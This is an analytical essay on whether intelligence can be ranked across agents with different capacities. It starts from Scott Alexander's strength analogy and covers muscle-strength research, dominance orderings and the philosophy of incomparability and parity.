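# Can the intelligence of agents with different capacities be compared? The Schwarzenegger analogy and its limits

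## What does the comparison with Tyson, Schwarzenegger and a grandmother claim?

Comparisons of intelligence rank agents, whether people, animals or computer programs, by how well they think. An adult physicist seems indisputably more intelligent than a toddler. But there is no agreed answer, and perhaps no answer at all, to whether a physicist is more intelligent than a composer, or a crow more intelligent than a chess program. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about why. Some think intelligence is a single quantity that is just hard to measure in these cases. Others think the word covers many separate abilities, and that nothing settles how much each should count.

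*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the first account intelligence realism and the second intelligence pluralism. One of its tests for distinguishing them is whether someone accepts the sentence "X is more intelligent than Y". Realists assert it freely across species and machines. Strict pluralists reject it as a category error, like asking whether Tuesday is heavier than Wednesday. People in the middle say only that X is more intelligent at a particular task.

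Scott Alexander defended the sentence, without endorsing the realist theory behind it, by comparing intelligence with strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten, 24 July 2023). Mike Tyson, the heavyweight boxer, is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, but there is no objective answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, the bodybuilder. People still use the word "strength", and Alexander thinks they are right to.

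### The charge of Platonism

The essay responds to a Twitter post that called arguments for an "intelligence explosion" Platonist. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Plato held that beautiful things are beautiful because they share in a Form of beauty, which exists apart from them. A Platonist about intelligence would likewise believe in an essence of intelligence, of which a toddler has a little, Einstein more, and a future machine a great deal. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a LessWrong reply to the essay, says the Twitter post also discussed a version of the explosion argument based on separate cognitive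 capacities and called it "much weaker".

Philosophers have made a similar charge without bringing in Plato. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, remarks that Good's claim reads most naturally if there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines, though he allows that David Chalmers may have shown how to state the argument without such a concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the point with a graph of intelligence against time. Unless intelligences fall into a linear order, there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis, so intelligence cannot be what is growing exponentially.

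These two accusations are different, because a person can believe that all agents can be ranked without believing in an essence that explains the ranking, just as one can rank cities by population without supposing that they contain a substance called population. Alexander denies the essence outright. His view of the ranking is less clear, since he concedes that some pairs of agents can't be ranked but still places frogs, cows, chimps and humans in order.

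### How the argument goes

Alexander describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". Two abilities correlate when people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Statisticians express this as a number that is 0 when skill at one doesn't help predict skill at the other and 1 when the two rise together perfectly. "Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for saying that he would beat her at lifting free weights, at a weight machine, at boxing and at wrestling, and that his biceps and grip are stronger than hers. Each of these claims is shorthand for narrower ones, such as that his grip is stronger when tested in a certain way on a certain date. Such comparisons are endless, and could include whether Tyson can lift an alligator faster than Schwarzenegger while standing on one foot in the Ozark Mountains. Speakers can't list them all, and in the grandmother's case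 they don't need to, because the narrower claims will almost certainly all be true or all be false together.

Narrower comparisons between Tyson and Schwarzenegger may favor different men. Perhaps Tyson would win a boxing match and Schwarzenegger would lift more, or one has better biceps and the other a better grip. Alexander offers these as possibilities and reports no measurements of either man. Saying that the question of who is stronger has no objective answer means that even a complete record of their lifts and bouts would not settle it, because the record would not include how much a lift should count relative to a bout.

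An imperfect correlation can be enough to rank people who are far apart, like Schwarzenegger and the grandmother, yet close to useless for people who are nearly level, like Schwarzenegger and Tyson. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's dominant hands and that of their other hands. If both follow the usual bell curve and two people are drawn at random, the one with the stronger dominant hand will also have the stronger other hand in about 77 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. If their dominant hands differ by three standard deviations, the figure rises to more than 99. (A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, and about two thirds of people lie within one of the average.) If the gap is a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure drops to about 53. The calculation holds for two people from the population in which the correlation was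 measured, a condition that becomes important later.

Alexander says that "strength" would be a worthless word, and people should drop it, if arm strength turned out to have no correlation with grip strength and neither had any with winning fights. He also says that a person who insisted that Tyson is objectively stronger than Schwarzenegger would be "reifying the concept", that is, treating a convenient summary as a thing in its own right. These two limits still allow the word in a wide range of cases, perhaps too wide. Under the first, even a very weak correlation could justify keeping the word, and the essay gives no figure below which a weak correlation would make the word more misleading than useful.

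Alexander then applies the same reasoning to intelligence. He takes "Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler" to mean that Einstein is better at arithmetic, word problems and riddles, reads with more understanding, and learns mechanical principles that let him build things faster. But for Einstein and Beethoven, Alexander gives the same answer he gave about Schwarzenegger, because Einstein was better at physics and Beethoven at composing. As evidence that the narrower abilities are correlated, he cites the SAT, the American college entrance test, on which verbal and mathematics scores correlate at 0.72, close to the figure for the two hands.

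The rest of the essay applies the concept to AI. The "Bitter Lesson" of its title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in AI research, in which systems that simply get more computing power and training data outperform systems into which researchers have carefully built their own understanding. Alexander takes this as a sign that thinking of intelligence as something general has served AI researchers well. He ends by imagining a "strength explosion", involving a box of steroids that only a strong person can open, to show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, though he says plainly that this does not make it likely.

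### Older versions of the analogy

The comparison between strength and intelligence is older than the essay. A LessWrong post, *There is no such thing as strength*, seems to predate it by some years, since its commenters cite Alexander's previous blog, Slate Star Codex. According to its author, the post parodies popular arguments against the existence of intelligence, race and rationality. It argues that strength is a myth because no definition covers lifting, running and throwing at once, some people run well and lift badly, and even asking what strength is begins to reify it. Its author explained below the post that each of these arguments has some truth in it but fails to establish the conclusion. One commenter accepted most of the parody as it stood. He wrote that a "Strength Quotient" really would throw information away, and that anyone who compared groups by it might mistake a difference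 in the balance between abilities for a difference in overall strength.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) does the same with size. The paper is a mock refutation of the prediction that machines will one day be larger than people. It argues that "human-level largeness" could mean human height, volume or weight, and that because there are endless ways to measure size, any future machine will surely be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter essay that recommends the paper, explains that arguments of this form prove too much. A container ship is clearly larger than a person by height, volume and weight, even though there are many ways to measure size.

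Alexander adds to the parodies, which mock the demand for a precise definition, by naming a pair that we cannot rank with the word and saying what evidence would make him give the word up. Schwarzenegger does not appear in the strength parody, though somebody may well have used him for this purpose before 2023.

### Capacities and orderings

A *capacity* is an ability to do one kind of task, such as arithmetic, lifting or remembering faces. A *capacity profile* lists an agent's level on each capacity under consideration. For example, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another post from the LessWrong circle, imagines three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each on a scale from 0 to 100, so an agent's profile might be (0, 42, 98).

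A *complete ordering* ranks any two agents, placing the first ahead of the second, behind it, or level with it. Height gives a complete ordering of people. A *partial ordering* ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Ancestry gives a partial ordering of a family, because it places a grandmother before her grandson but doesn't rank two cousins.

Here are profiles for the essay's characters, with a forklift truck added. The scores are invented.

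| Capacity | Grandmother | Tyson | Schwarzenegger | Forklift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 10 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Boxing | 2 | 99 | 45 | none |
| Gripping | 15 | 80 | 88 | none |

If one person counts as stronger than another only when they do better on every measure of strength, then Tyson and Schwarzenegger both rank above the grandmother, but neither ranks above the other. This partial ordering matches what Alexander says about all three people.

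Two people can be unranked in strength without being equally strong. If Tyson and Schwarzenegger were exactly equal, adding one kilogram to Tyson's best lift would make him the stronger man. Hardly anyone would call him stronger for that, which suggests that the two were not equal on a common scale.

### Three comparisons

The grandmother and Tyson have the same capacities, such as lifting, gripping and punching, but he is far better at each. Alexander's argument that the word is useful rests on this "grandmother comparison".

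In the Schwarzenegger comparison, the two agents again have the same capacities, but each is better at some of them. We can call these *crossing profiles*, because the agents' lines would cross on a chart. We can still say that Schwarzenegger is the stronger lifter, but we can't say that either agent is stronger without qualification.

The forklift comparison is between a person and an agent with different capacities. A forklift can raise a load that no human could move, but it cannot box at all, whereas the grandmother can box badly. Its entry in the table is therefore "none" instead of a low number. Writing 0 would already be a decision about how to treat an ability that an agent lacks. The essay has no example like the forklift, because its examples of strength are all people, who have the same kinds of muscles in the same places.

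Alexander also extends the comparison beyond people, writing that humans do better than chimps, cows or fish on both the verbal and the mathematical SAT, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, does better on both than its predecessors GPT-3 and GPT-2. Comparing the models is fair in the same way as the comparison with a grandmother, since all of them take in text and produce text. The comparison with fish is not fair, because a fish cannot take the SAT and so has no score, and a correlation between two scores among American teenagers is not evidence about animals that have neither. Alexander does note that birds navigate very well by instinct and that humans are not smarter than chimps in every way. These points concede that one agent can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others, but the essay never separately considers an agent that lacks an ability entirely.

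In the essay's defence, its main example, Einstein and a toddler, already involves an ability that one of them lacks. Most toddlers cannot read at all, yet nobody hesitates to rank Einstein above them. He can do something they cannot, and they don't surpass him in anything on the essay's list. The forklift is a harder case because it lacks most of a person's abilities but far exceeds a person in the one they share.

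*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* opens with questions that deliberately mix the cases, such as whether GPT-4 or a trained monkey is better at football. Its author guesses that in a football exam with a written and a physical part, GPT-4 would do very well on the written part and score zero on the physical part "on disqualification", while the monkey would fail the written part and might manage tolerably with the ball. The author accepts that "intelligence" is a useful word for the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but declines to say whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car, because the two are built too differently for the question to be a good one.

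## Does physical strength itself give a single ordering?

Alexander's defence of the word "strength" depends on different strengths going together, and he cites a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. But the two hands have the same muscles and do the same squeeze on the same device, so comparing them comes close to measuring one ability twice. Comparing different muscles doing different jobs is a fairer test.

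### Grip and the rest of the body

Doctors would find it convenient if grip could stand for the strength of the whole body, because a grip test takes seconds and needs only a cheap dynamometer, a device that records force. Wind and colleagues (2010), in *Is grip strength a predictor for total muscle strength in healthy children*, tested 384 healthy Dutch people aged 8 to 20. They measured each person's grip, then added up the force of the muscles that raise the arm sideways, lift the thigh and pull up the foot. Grip correlated with this total at between 0.74 and 0.89, which was about as well as one hand's grip correlated with the other's, or better. Some of this agreement probably comes from growth, since a large 18-year-old is stronger than a small 8-year-old in every muscle group. When Wind and colleagues controlled for body weight, the correlations fell to between 0.49 and 0.56.

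The correlation is weaker among adults of similar age. Yeung, Reijnierse and colleagues (2018), in *Handgrip Strength Cannot Be Assumed a Proxy for Overall Muscle Strength*, compared grip strength with knee extension strength, the force with which a seated person can straighten a leg, in five groups totalling 960 people, analysing men and women separately. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.45 in healthy adults, young and old, and 0.54 in patients at a geriatric clinic. At 0.45, the person with the stronger grip also has the stronger leg in about 65 pairs out of 100, compared with 77 for the two hands. Even if two people's grips differ by three standard deviations, the one with the weaker grip will have the stronger leg about one time in seven.

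Earlier studies found much closer agreement. Yeung and colleagues cite one of 155 people, with correlations of 0.70 for men and 0.82 for women, and another of 164 people, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.96. They suggest that the earlier studies admitted only people who could walk unaided, and that the participants may have differed in how active they were. Age may matter too, because the earlier samples ranged from about 20 to almost 90 and so compared frail people with vigorous ones. However, when Yeung and colleagues pooled most of their own groups, the correlation stayed low to moderate, though those groups had used different measuring devices, which could have weakened it.

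In *Association between handgrip strength, balance, and knee flexion/extension strength in older adults*, Alonso, Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) found a moderate correlation between grip and knee strength, but none between grip and the ability to stand still without swaying. They concluded that grip could serve as an indicator of overall strength when doctors screen older women. This is compatible with Yeung's warning, because screening only has to identify people who are probably weak. Ranking individuals requires putting each pair in the right order, and a correlation of about 0.5 is too low for that unless the two people differ greatly in strength.

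### Kinds of strength

Fleishman, Kremer and Shoup (1961) concluded in *The Dimensions of Physical Fitness* that there was no general strength factor. They gave 201 American Navy recruits, on average 18 years old, 30 tests that included chin-ups, sprints, jumps, a rope climb and pulls on a dynamometer. A single underlying strength should have made all the tests correlate well with one another, but many didn't. They also found that strength didn't divide by body part, as one would expect, into arm strength and leg strength.

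They then applied factor analysis, a technique that looks for groups of tests that correlate with one another and describes each group by a "factor", an ability its tests seem to share. A test's "loading" on a factor shows how closely the two go together, on the same scale as a correlation. Three main factors came out:

- Static strength is the greatest force a person can exert against a heavy or immovable object.
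- Dynamic strength is the ability to hold up or move one's own body repeatedly or for a long time.
- Explosive strength is the ability to put a burst of energy into a jump, a sprint or a throw.

A smaller factor covered the muscles of the trunk. Hand grip loaded 0.72 on static strength but only 0.09 on dynamic strength, while chin-ups loaded 0.81 on dynamic strength and −0.05 on static strength. Arm pull and grip were correlated among these recruits, as Alexander's case for the word requires. But the force a recruit could exert on a dynamometer predicted little about how many chin-ups he could do, although he used his arms for both.

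Fleishman and colleagues also reported very low correlations among the three factors. This is less informative than it seems, because the method they used to calculate the factors keeps them uncorrelated. Their recruits were also healthy young men in the sixth week of basic training, who differ from one another much less than people in the general population do.

Vickers (2011), in *Construct Validity of Physical Fitness Tests*, reanalyzed 85 samples from 68 studies using a model in which the factors can correlate. His "maximum force" roughly matches Fleishman's static strength, "power" matches explosive strength, and "muscular endurance" matches dynamic strength. He added cardiovascular endurance, which he measured mainly by distance running.

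| | Power | Muscular endurance | Cardiovascular endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum force | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Power | | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Muscular endurance | | | 0.60 |

These figures describe the underlying abilities after the model has allowed for measurement error, so scores on two actual tests will usually correlate less strongly. For instance, *Handgrip strength predicts leg power but not cardiorespiratory fitness in children* reports that, among 118 Saudi boys, grip strength had a correlation of 0.44 with the standing long jump and 0.22 with a shuttle run that tests endurance.

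Vickers's results restore some of the generality that Fleishman's method had excluded. People who are better at one kind of exertion tend to be better at the others, except that maximum force hardly predicts performance in distance running. Few speakers would call distance running a test of strength, and strength looks unified partly because the word leaves it out and covers a group of abilities that people had already chosen for their resemblance.

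Alexander's parallel between strength and intelligence still holds if we compare different kinds of strength, which is fairer than comparing the two hands. His correlation between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, 0.72, is higher than most of the correlations between different kinds of strength. So if strength is coherent enough to deserve a word, intelligence among people who take the SAT deserves one at least as much. But the fairer comparison weakens the idea that strength is a simple quantity and intelligence might not be.

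### Why strengths rise together in one body

Alexander attributes the correlations to causes that affect many muscles at once. Age damages muscle throughout the body, testosterone and steroids make muscles grow, and some people train all their muscles because they enjoy sport or want to look strong.

The most direct of these causes is how much muscle a person has. *Effect of maturation on the relationship between muscle size and force production* reports the grip force and forearm muscle volume, measured by magnetic resonance imaging, of 46 boys, adolescents and men. Volume accounted for 90% of the variation in grip force. The boys had weaker grips because they had less muscle, since force per unit of volume did not differ between the age groups. Hormones add muscle at puberty, when boys' grip strength rises steeply, as *Predictive analysis of dominant hand grip strength among young children*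 notes. In old age people move less and lose muscle, which *The Controversial Relationship between Body Mass Index and Handgrip Strength* links to their weaker grip.

Some common causes may lie outside the muscles. Fleishman and colleagues mention experiments where exercising one arm for a long time somewhat strengthened the other, and suggest that the nervous system and the circulation may contribute to strength in general. But the common causes don't affect every muscle equally. Yeung and colleagues cite evidence that leg muscles weaken faster with age than arm muscles, and that more active older people have stronger knees but not stronger grips.

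This helps explain why we can confidently rank Tyson above the grandmother even though the correlations within each group are modest. They differ in age, sex, size and training, and all of these differences favor him on nearly every test. Tyson and Schwarzenegger were both large men who trained for a living, so these common causes separate them much less. They differ mostly in that Tyson trained as a boxer and Schwarzenegger as a bodybuilder.

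Body weight affects different kinds of strength in opposite directions. Among the Navy recruits, it had a loading of 0.70 on static strength and −0.43 on dynamic strength. Heavier recruits tended to squeeze and pull harder but do fewer chin-ups. In a chin-up, a person lifts his own body, so extra weight adds load as well as muscle.

### Strength for one's weight

This effect is much larger between animals of very different sizes, and it can reverse a ranking. An elephant can push over a tree that an ant could not move, yet people often call ants stronger because they carry many times their own weight.

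Geometry accounts for most of the reversal. The force a muscle can exert depends roughly on its cross-section, the area one would see by cutting across it, because a thicker muscle has more fibres pulling side by side. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its muscles have four times the cross-section, but its body has eight times the volume and so eight times the weight. It is four times as strong in total and half as strong for its weight. In general, for animals of the same shape and length *L*,

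force ∝ *L*², mass ∝ *L*³, so force ∝ mass^(2/3) and force ÷ mass ∝ mass^(−1/3).

A 5-tonne elephant is a billion times heavier than a 5-milligram ant. By this rule, the elephant exerts a million times as much force as the ant, but the ant exerts a thousand times as much force for its weight. These figures are rough because real ants and elephants have different shapes, but the elephant clearly exerts more force in total and the ant more for its weight.

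Neither ranking is the true one, because total force matters for dragging a log and force relative to weight matters for climbing one. The ant wins the second comparison even though the calculation assumes the same muscle quality for both animals.

Chimpanzees are closer to people in size, and their muscle does differ from ours. Experiments in the 1920s seemed to show that chimpanzees were three to four times as strong as men for their weight, but *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* advises scepticism because the methods were poor and nobody replicated the result. According to *A Comparison of the Force-Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, a later study found no difference in absolute strength, though the chimpanzees were still stronger for their weight. O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal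 muscle evolution* and put the chimpanzees' advantage at about 1.5 times for their body mass.

To find the cause, O'Neill and colleagues then examined single chimpanzee muscle fibres, which contracted much as human fibres do. But about 67% of the fibres in chimpanzee muscle were fast-twitch fibres, which contract and tire quickly. Computer models of whole muscles suggested that, during movement, a chimpanzee muscle produces 1.35 times the force and power of a human muscle of similar size, partly because of the mix of fibres and partly because of their length. Queeno, Reiser and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and African ape myosin heavy chain content* that slow fibres predominate in the human pelvis and legs. O'Neill and colleagues propose that human ancestors lost force and power as natural selection favored muscle that could contract repeatedly while using little energy.

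If they are right, studies of people would not reveal why chimpanzees and humans have crossing profiles. Among people, more muscle helps with many tasks at once, but a single change in muscle between the two species reduced one ability and improved another. Abilities that are positively correlated within a species may therefore not go together when we compare it with a different species.

Performance on even a single task can be hard to compare fairly between species. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports an experiment in which 42 humans, 5 chimpanzees and 6 macaques raised weights by pulling, and the humans did worse by a factor of almost two. A commentary on the experiment, *Jocks versus Geeks*, points out that the species distribute their muscle differently between arms and legs, may get different leverage from the apparatus, and may not try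 equally hard, since the animals were pulling for food. The experiment may therefore not have measured the same ability in each species.

### Cranes and forklifts

A crane can lift more than any person, but it has no grip to measure, cannot throw a punch, and cannot recover its balance when pushed. The forklift in the earlier table lacks most of these abilities too. Neither machine has muscles, hormones or a training routine that would raise several strengths together, so an engineer can give a crane a more powerful motor and a stronger cable without giving it any of the abilities it lacks.

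Different kinds of strength are correlated in humans, but that gives us no reason to infer anything else about a crane from the weight it can lift. "The crane is stronger than Tyson" still makes sense on a building site, where everybody knows the job is to raise a steel beam. It is true because the crane can raise the beam and Tyson cannot.

Saying that Tyson is stronger than the grandmother sums up many comparisons, but saying that a crane is stronger than Tyson means only that it can lift more. Sometimes even "lifting" is too vague. A crane can lift less as its arm reaches further out, so one crane may lift more than another close to its base but less thirty metres out. To say which is stronger, we need to know how far the load is from the base.

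## When does one agent outrank another without any weighting?

If one agent is better than another at everything we compare them on, it ranks higher however much each ability counts. This relation is called dominance. By contrast, we can't say whether a crane is stronger than Tyson without first deciding which abilities matter.

### Dominance

Suppose we measure *n* capacities and write *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for one agent's levels and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for another's. The first agent dominates the second if

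*x*ᵢ ≥ *y*ᵢ for every capacity *i*, and *x*ᵢ > *y*ᵢ for at least one.

Here are four people with invented scores.

| | Physics | Composing | Riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 98 | 20 | 85 |
| Beethoven | 10 | 99 | 70 |
| Physics teacher | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Toddler | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Einstein dominates the teacher, and all three adults dominate the toddler, so dominance ranks four of the six pairs. It doesn't rank Beethoven against Einstein or the teacher, because he is better than both at composing and worse than both at physics. The ordering is therefore partial, but it is still an ordering, because two agents can never dominate each other, and if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C.

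Dominance depends only on who is ahead on each capacity. Marking physics out of 1,000 instead of 100 wouldn't change the ranking, and we don't have to decide how many points of composing a point of physics is worth. But adding a capacity can end dominance. If the toddler turned out to be better than Einstein at hide-and-seek, Einstein would no longer dominate the toddler once we added hide-and-seek to the table. Adding capacities can't create dominance between two agents who are each ahead on something, because each will still be ahead on that capacity in the longer list.

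In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", whose application depends on several dimensions. They consider the rule that one person is at least as healthy as another only if they are at least as healthy in every respect, and object that it leads to "rampant incompleteness", because it leaves so many pairs of people unranked. The number of unranked pairs depends on the population and on how many respects are compared.

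### How often does one person lead on everything?

Take two people at random and give them two tests on which scores follow the bell curve and correlate at *r*. The tests agree about who is better if the first person leads on both or trails on both. The gap between the two people on one test also correlates at *r* with the gap on the other. A formula that SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* credits to Sheppard (1898) gives the chance that both gaps are negative as 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. The chance that both are positive is the same, so

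chance that the tests agree = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the angle in radians. At *r* = 0, this is 50%. At 0.72, the correlation that Alexander cites for the two halves of the SAT, it is about 76%. So even with two closely related tests, about a quarter of random pairs have crossing profiles.

Dominance becomes much rarer with more tests. If ten tests are independent, each person has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of leading on all ten, so the chance that either one does is about 0.2%. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the figure is 2/11, or about 18%. This follows from an integral for equally correlated scores in Rinott and Rotar (2001), *A remark on quadrant normal probabilities in high dimensions*, but it can also be shown more simply. If we draw eleven independent random numbers and subtract the eleventh from each of the other ten, the resulting gaps have a correlation of exactly 0.5. There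 is a one in eleven chance that the eleventh number is the smallest, which makes all ten gaps positive, and the same chance that it is the largest, which makes them all negative.

The same reasoning gives 2/(*t* + 1) for *t* tests.

| Number of tests | Independent tests | Every pair correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 2% |

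Correlation therefore makes dominance far more common, by a factor of 90 with ten tests. But in most random pairs from a single population, each person still outscores the other on at least one test, as in the Schwarzenegger comparison. Such pairs become more common as the number of tests grows.

### The grandmother without correlations

The grandmother and Tyson are not a random pair. We can model them as one person drawn from each of two groups whose average scores differ by four standard deviations on each of ten tests, assuming the tests are independent within each group. The gap between two such people on a test averages 4 and has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the average gap is 2.83 standard deviations above zero. The person from the stronger group therefore leads on any one test about 99.8% of the time, and on all ten about 98% of the time. The chance of leading on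 all ten falls to 84% if the groups differ by three standard deviations, 44% if they differ by two, and 6% if they differ by one.

Raising the correlation within each group from 0 to 0.5 barely changes the first figure, which stays at about 98%. With a gap this large and a list this short, the figure is high even without correlation within the groups.

This is a problem for Alexander's explanation of the grandmother case in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, where the usefulness of "strength" depends on correlations. Even if arm strength, grip strength and fighting ability were uncorrelated among grandmothers and among boxers, Tyson would still win at all of them. "Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" would still be true and would still summarize those victories.

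Correlation within groups doesn't guarantee dominance either. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 in each of two groups, but the first group averages four standard deviations higher on one test and four lower on the other. If we draw one member from each group, each will almost always beat the other on one test. Chimpanzees and humans may be a milder case, if the change that reduced the force of human ancestors' muscles also increased their endurance.

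Alexander can reasonably reply that a gap on all ten tests needs an explanation. If ten abilities were independent throughout a population, fewer than one person in ten million billion would be two standard deviations above average on all of them. People like Tyson exist because youth, sex, size and training each raise many kinds of strength. These common causes also make the kinds of strength correlate across the whole population. If we mix equal numbers from the two groups above, any two tests correlate at 0.8 in the mixture, even though they correlate at 0 within each group, because anyone with a high score on one test probably belongs to the stronger group. Alexander can say that this is the correlation he meant.

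His argument then needs different evidence. To show that one agent dominates another from a different group, we have to compare the groups on each capacity, or find a common cause that raises every capacity in one group above its level in the other. A correlation of 0.72 among people who take the SAT describes differences within one fairly narrow group. It doesn't show that Einstein outscores a toddler on every test, and Einstein would do so even if the correlation were zero.

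Correlation within groups does matter when the list of tests is long. Alexander says there are potentially infinitely many narrower claims about strength. With a thousand independent tests and the same gap of four standard deviations, the person from the stronger group leads on all of them in only about 10% of pairs, because the weaker person will probably win at least one test out of a thousand, even though a win on any given test is very unlikely. If the tests correlate at 0.5 within each group, the figure rises to about 76%. Correlation also lets us predict unobserved results. Someone who has only seen Tyson lift weights can guess that he has a strong grip, and a word that supports such guesses is more useful than one that only summarizes past results.

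### What do crossing profiles leave open?

Alexander holds that we can't objectively say whether Einstein or Beethoven was smarter. Philosophers have studied such cases mostly by comparing goods, such as careers or works of art, and their work suggests four things that this might mean:

- Einstein and Beethoven are equally intelligent.
- It is vague which of them is more intelligent, as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. John Broome gives this account of hard comparisons between goods.
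- They are incomparable. It is false that either is more intelligent, and also false that they are equal. Joseph Raz defended this possibility for goods.
- They are "on a par", which is Ruth Chang's name for a fourth way in which two things can compare, besides better, worse and equal.

The standard argument against equality is the *small-improvement argument*. Raz's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents it, compares successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

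To apply this to intelligence, imagine Einstein-plus, who is exactly like Einstein except that he is a little better at riddles.

1. Einstein is not more intelligent than Beethoven, and Beethoven is not more intelligent than Einstein.
2. Einstein-plus is more intelligent than Einstein.
3. Einstein-plus is not more intelligent than Beethoven.

Suppose that Einstein and Beethoven are equally intelligent. Then anyone more intelligent than Einstein is also more intelligent than Beethoven. Einstein-plus is more intelligent than Einstein, by the second premise, so he must be more intelligent than Beethoven, which contradicts the third premise. If the premises are true, then Einstein and Beethoven are not equally intelligent and, by the first premise, neither is more intelligent than the other, so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

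The second premise is secure because Einstein-plus dominates Einstein. The third is plausible because the number of riddles Einstein can solve is surely not what stops us from placing him above Beethoven. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, reaches the same conclusion about people in general, writing that two people with different mental abilities "could not be precisely equally intelligent".

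The first premise is easier to dispute, because one of the two men may be more intelligent without anyone knowing which. This objection would make sense if intelligence were a hidden quantity, but it fits badly with Alexander's view that even a complete record of what both men could do would not settle who is more intelligent.

#### Vagueness

Someone who treats such comparisons as vague can say that the first premise is neither clearly true nor clearly false. In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's theory of this kind, there are many acceptable ways of combining the dimensions of a word like "intelligent" into an overall ranking. Einstein is definitely more intelligent than the toddler if all the acceptable rankings place him higher, but it is indefinite whether he or Beethoven is more intelligent if some rankings favor Einstein and others Beethoven. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it almost incontestable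 that an agent who leads another on every dimension also leads overall, so all the acceptable rankings agree about such pairs.

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue against incomparability from the way people reason with comparatives. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we immediately conclude that Kyle's is better. Likewise, we infer "Einstein is more intelligent than Beethoven" from "Beethoven is not as intelligent as Einstein". If the two men were incomparable, this inference would be a mistake, because the second sentence would be true and the first false. Dorr and colleagues conclude that any two things to which a comparative applies must rank as more, less or equal, though it can be vague which.

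They quote an opposing view from Hans Kamp, who in 1975 imagined that Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems. People treat both abilities as signs of cleverness and have no rule for weighing one against the other. Kamp thought that until somebody chooses a rule, neither "Smith is cleverer" nor "Jones is cleverer" is true. The inference about Taylor and Kyle is some evidence against him, but it may seem natural only because people have usually settled, at least roughly, what counts before they compare things.

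Broome tried to prove that incomparability and vagueness can't exist together. In a series of physicists ranging from a very poor one to one far better than Einstein, Beethoven is more intelligent than those at the bottom and less intelligent than those at the top. Suppose that he is incomparable with some in the middle, and that the upper edge of this middle zone is vague. Near that edge, some physicist is definitely not less intelligent than Beethoven, and it is not false that he is more intelligent. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that this physicist *is* then more intelligent, since the comparison can only favor him. That means the edge is not vague there, which contradicts the supposition. Because nobody can believe that such edges are perfectly sharp, Broome gives up incomparability.

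Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that nothing is incomparable in this sense, but they reject his principle. In one counterexample, a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier, so it must already include at least some of the crown. But the statue is also definitely not heavier than all the bronze, crown included, and it is not definitely false that all the bronze is heavier than the statue. By the principle, all the bronze is heavier, so the statue must leave out some of the crown. The principle therefore implies that only part of the crown belongs to the statue, which is absurd.

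#### Parity

Chang argues that things can be comparable even when none of the three usual relations holds. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, but the argument also works for intelligence. Beethoven is clearly more intelligent than a hopeless physicist, so the two are comparable. Suppose the physicist gets better at physics a little at a time until he is as good as Einstein. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement, in one respect, could make a comparable pair incomparable. If none does, Beethoven and Einstein are comparable. Since the small-improvement argument shows that neither is ahead and they aren't equal, they must stand in a fourth relation.

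Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". It resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap. Chang was aware of this objection and denied that her argument depends on vagueness, but a person who is already unsure whether Einstein and Beethoven are comparable has little reason to trust each small step in the argument.

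Parfit defends a view close to parity. He points out that Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein a greater genius than many bad composers, so comparing geniuses across fields must be meaningful. He thinks Einstein and Bach were probably "imprecisely" equal, and that this imprecision would remain even if our concepts were perfectly sharp and we knew all the facts.

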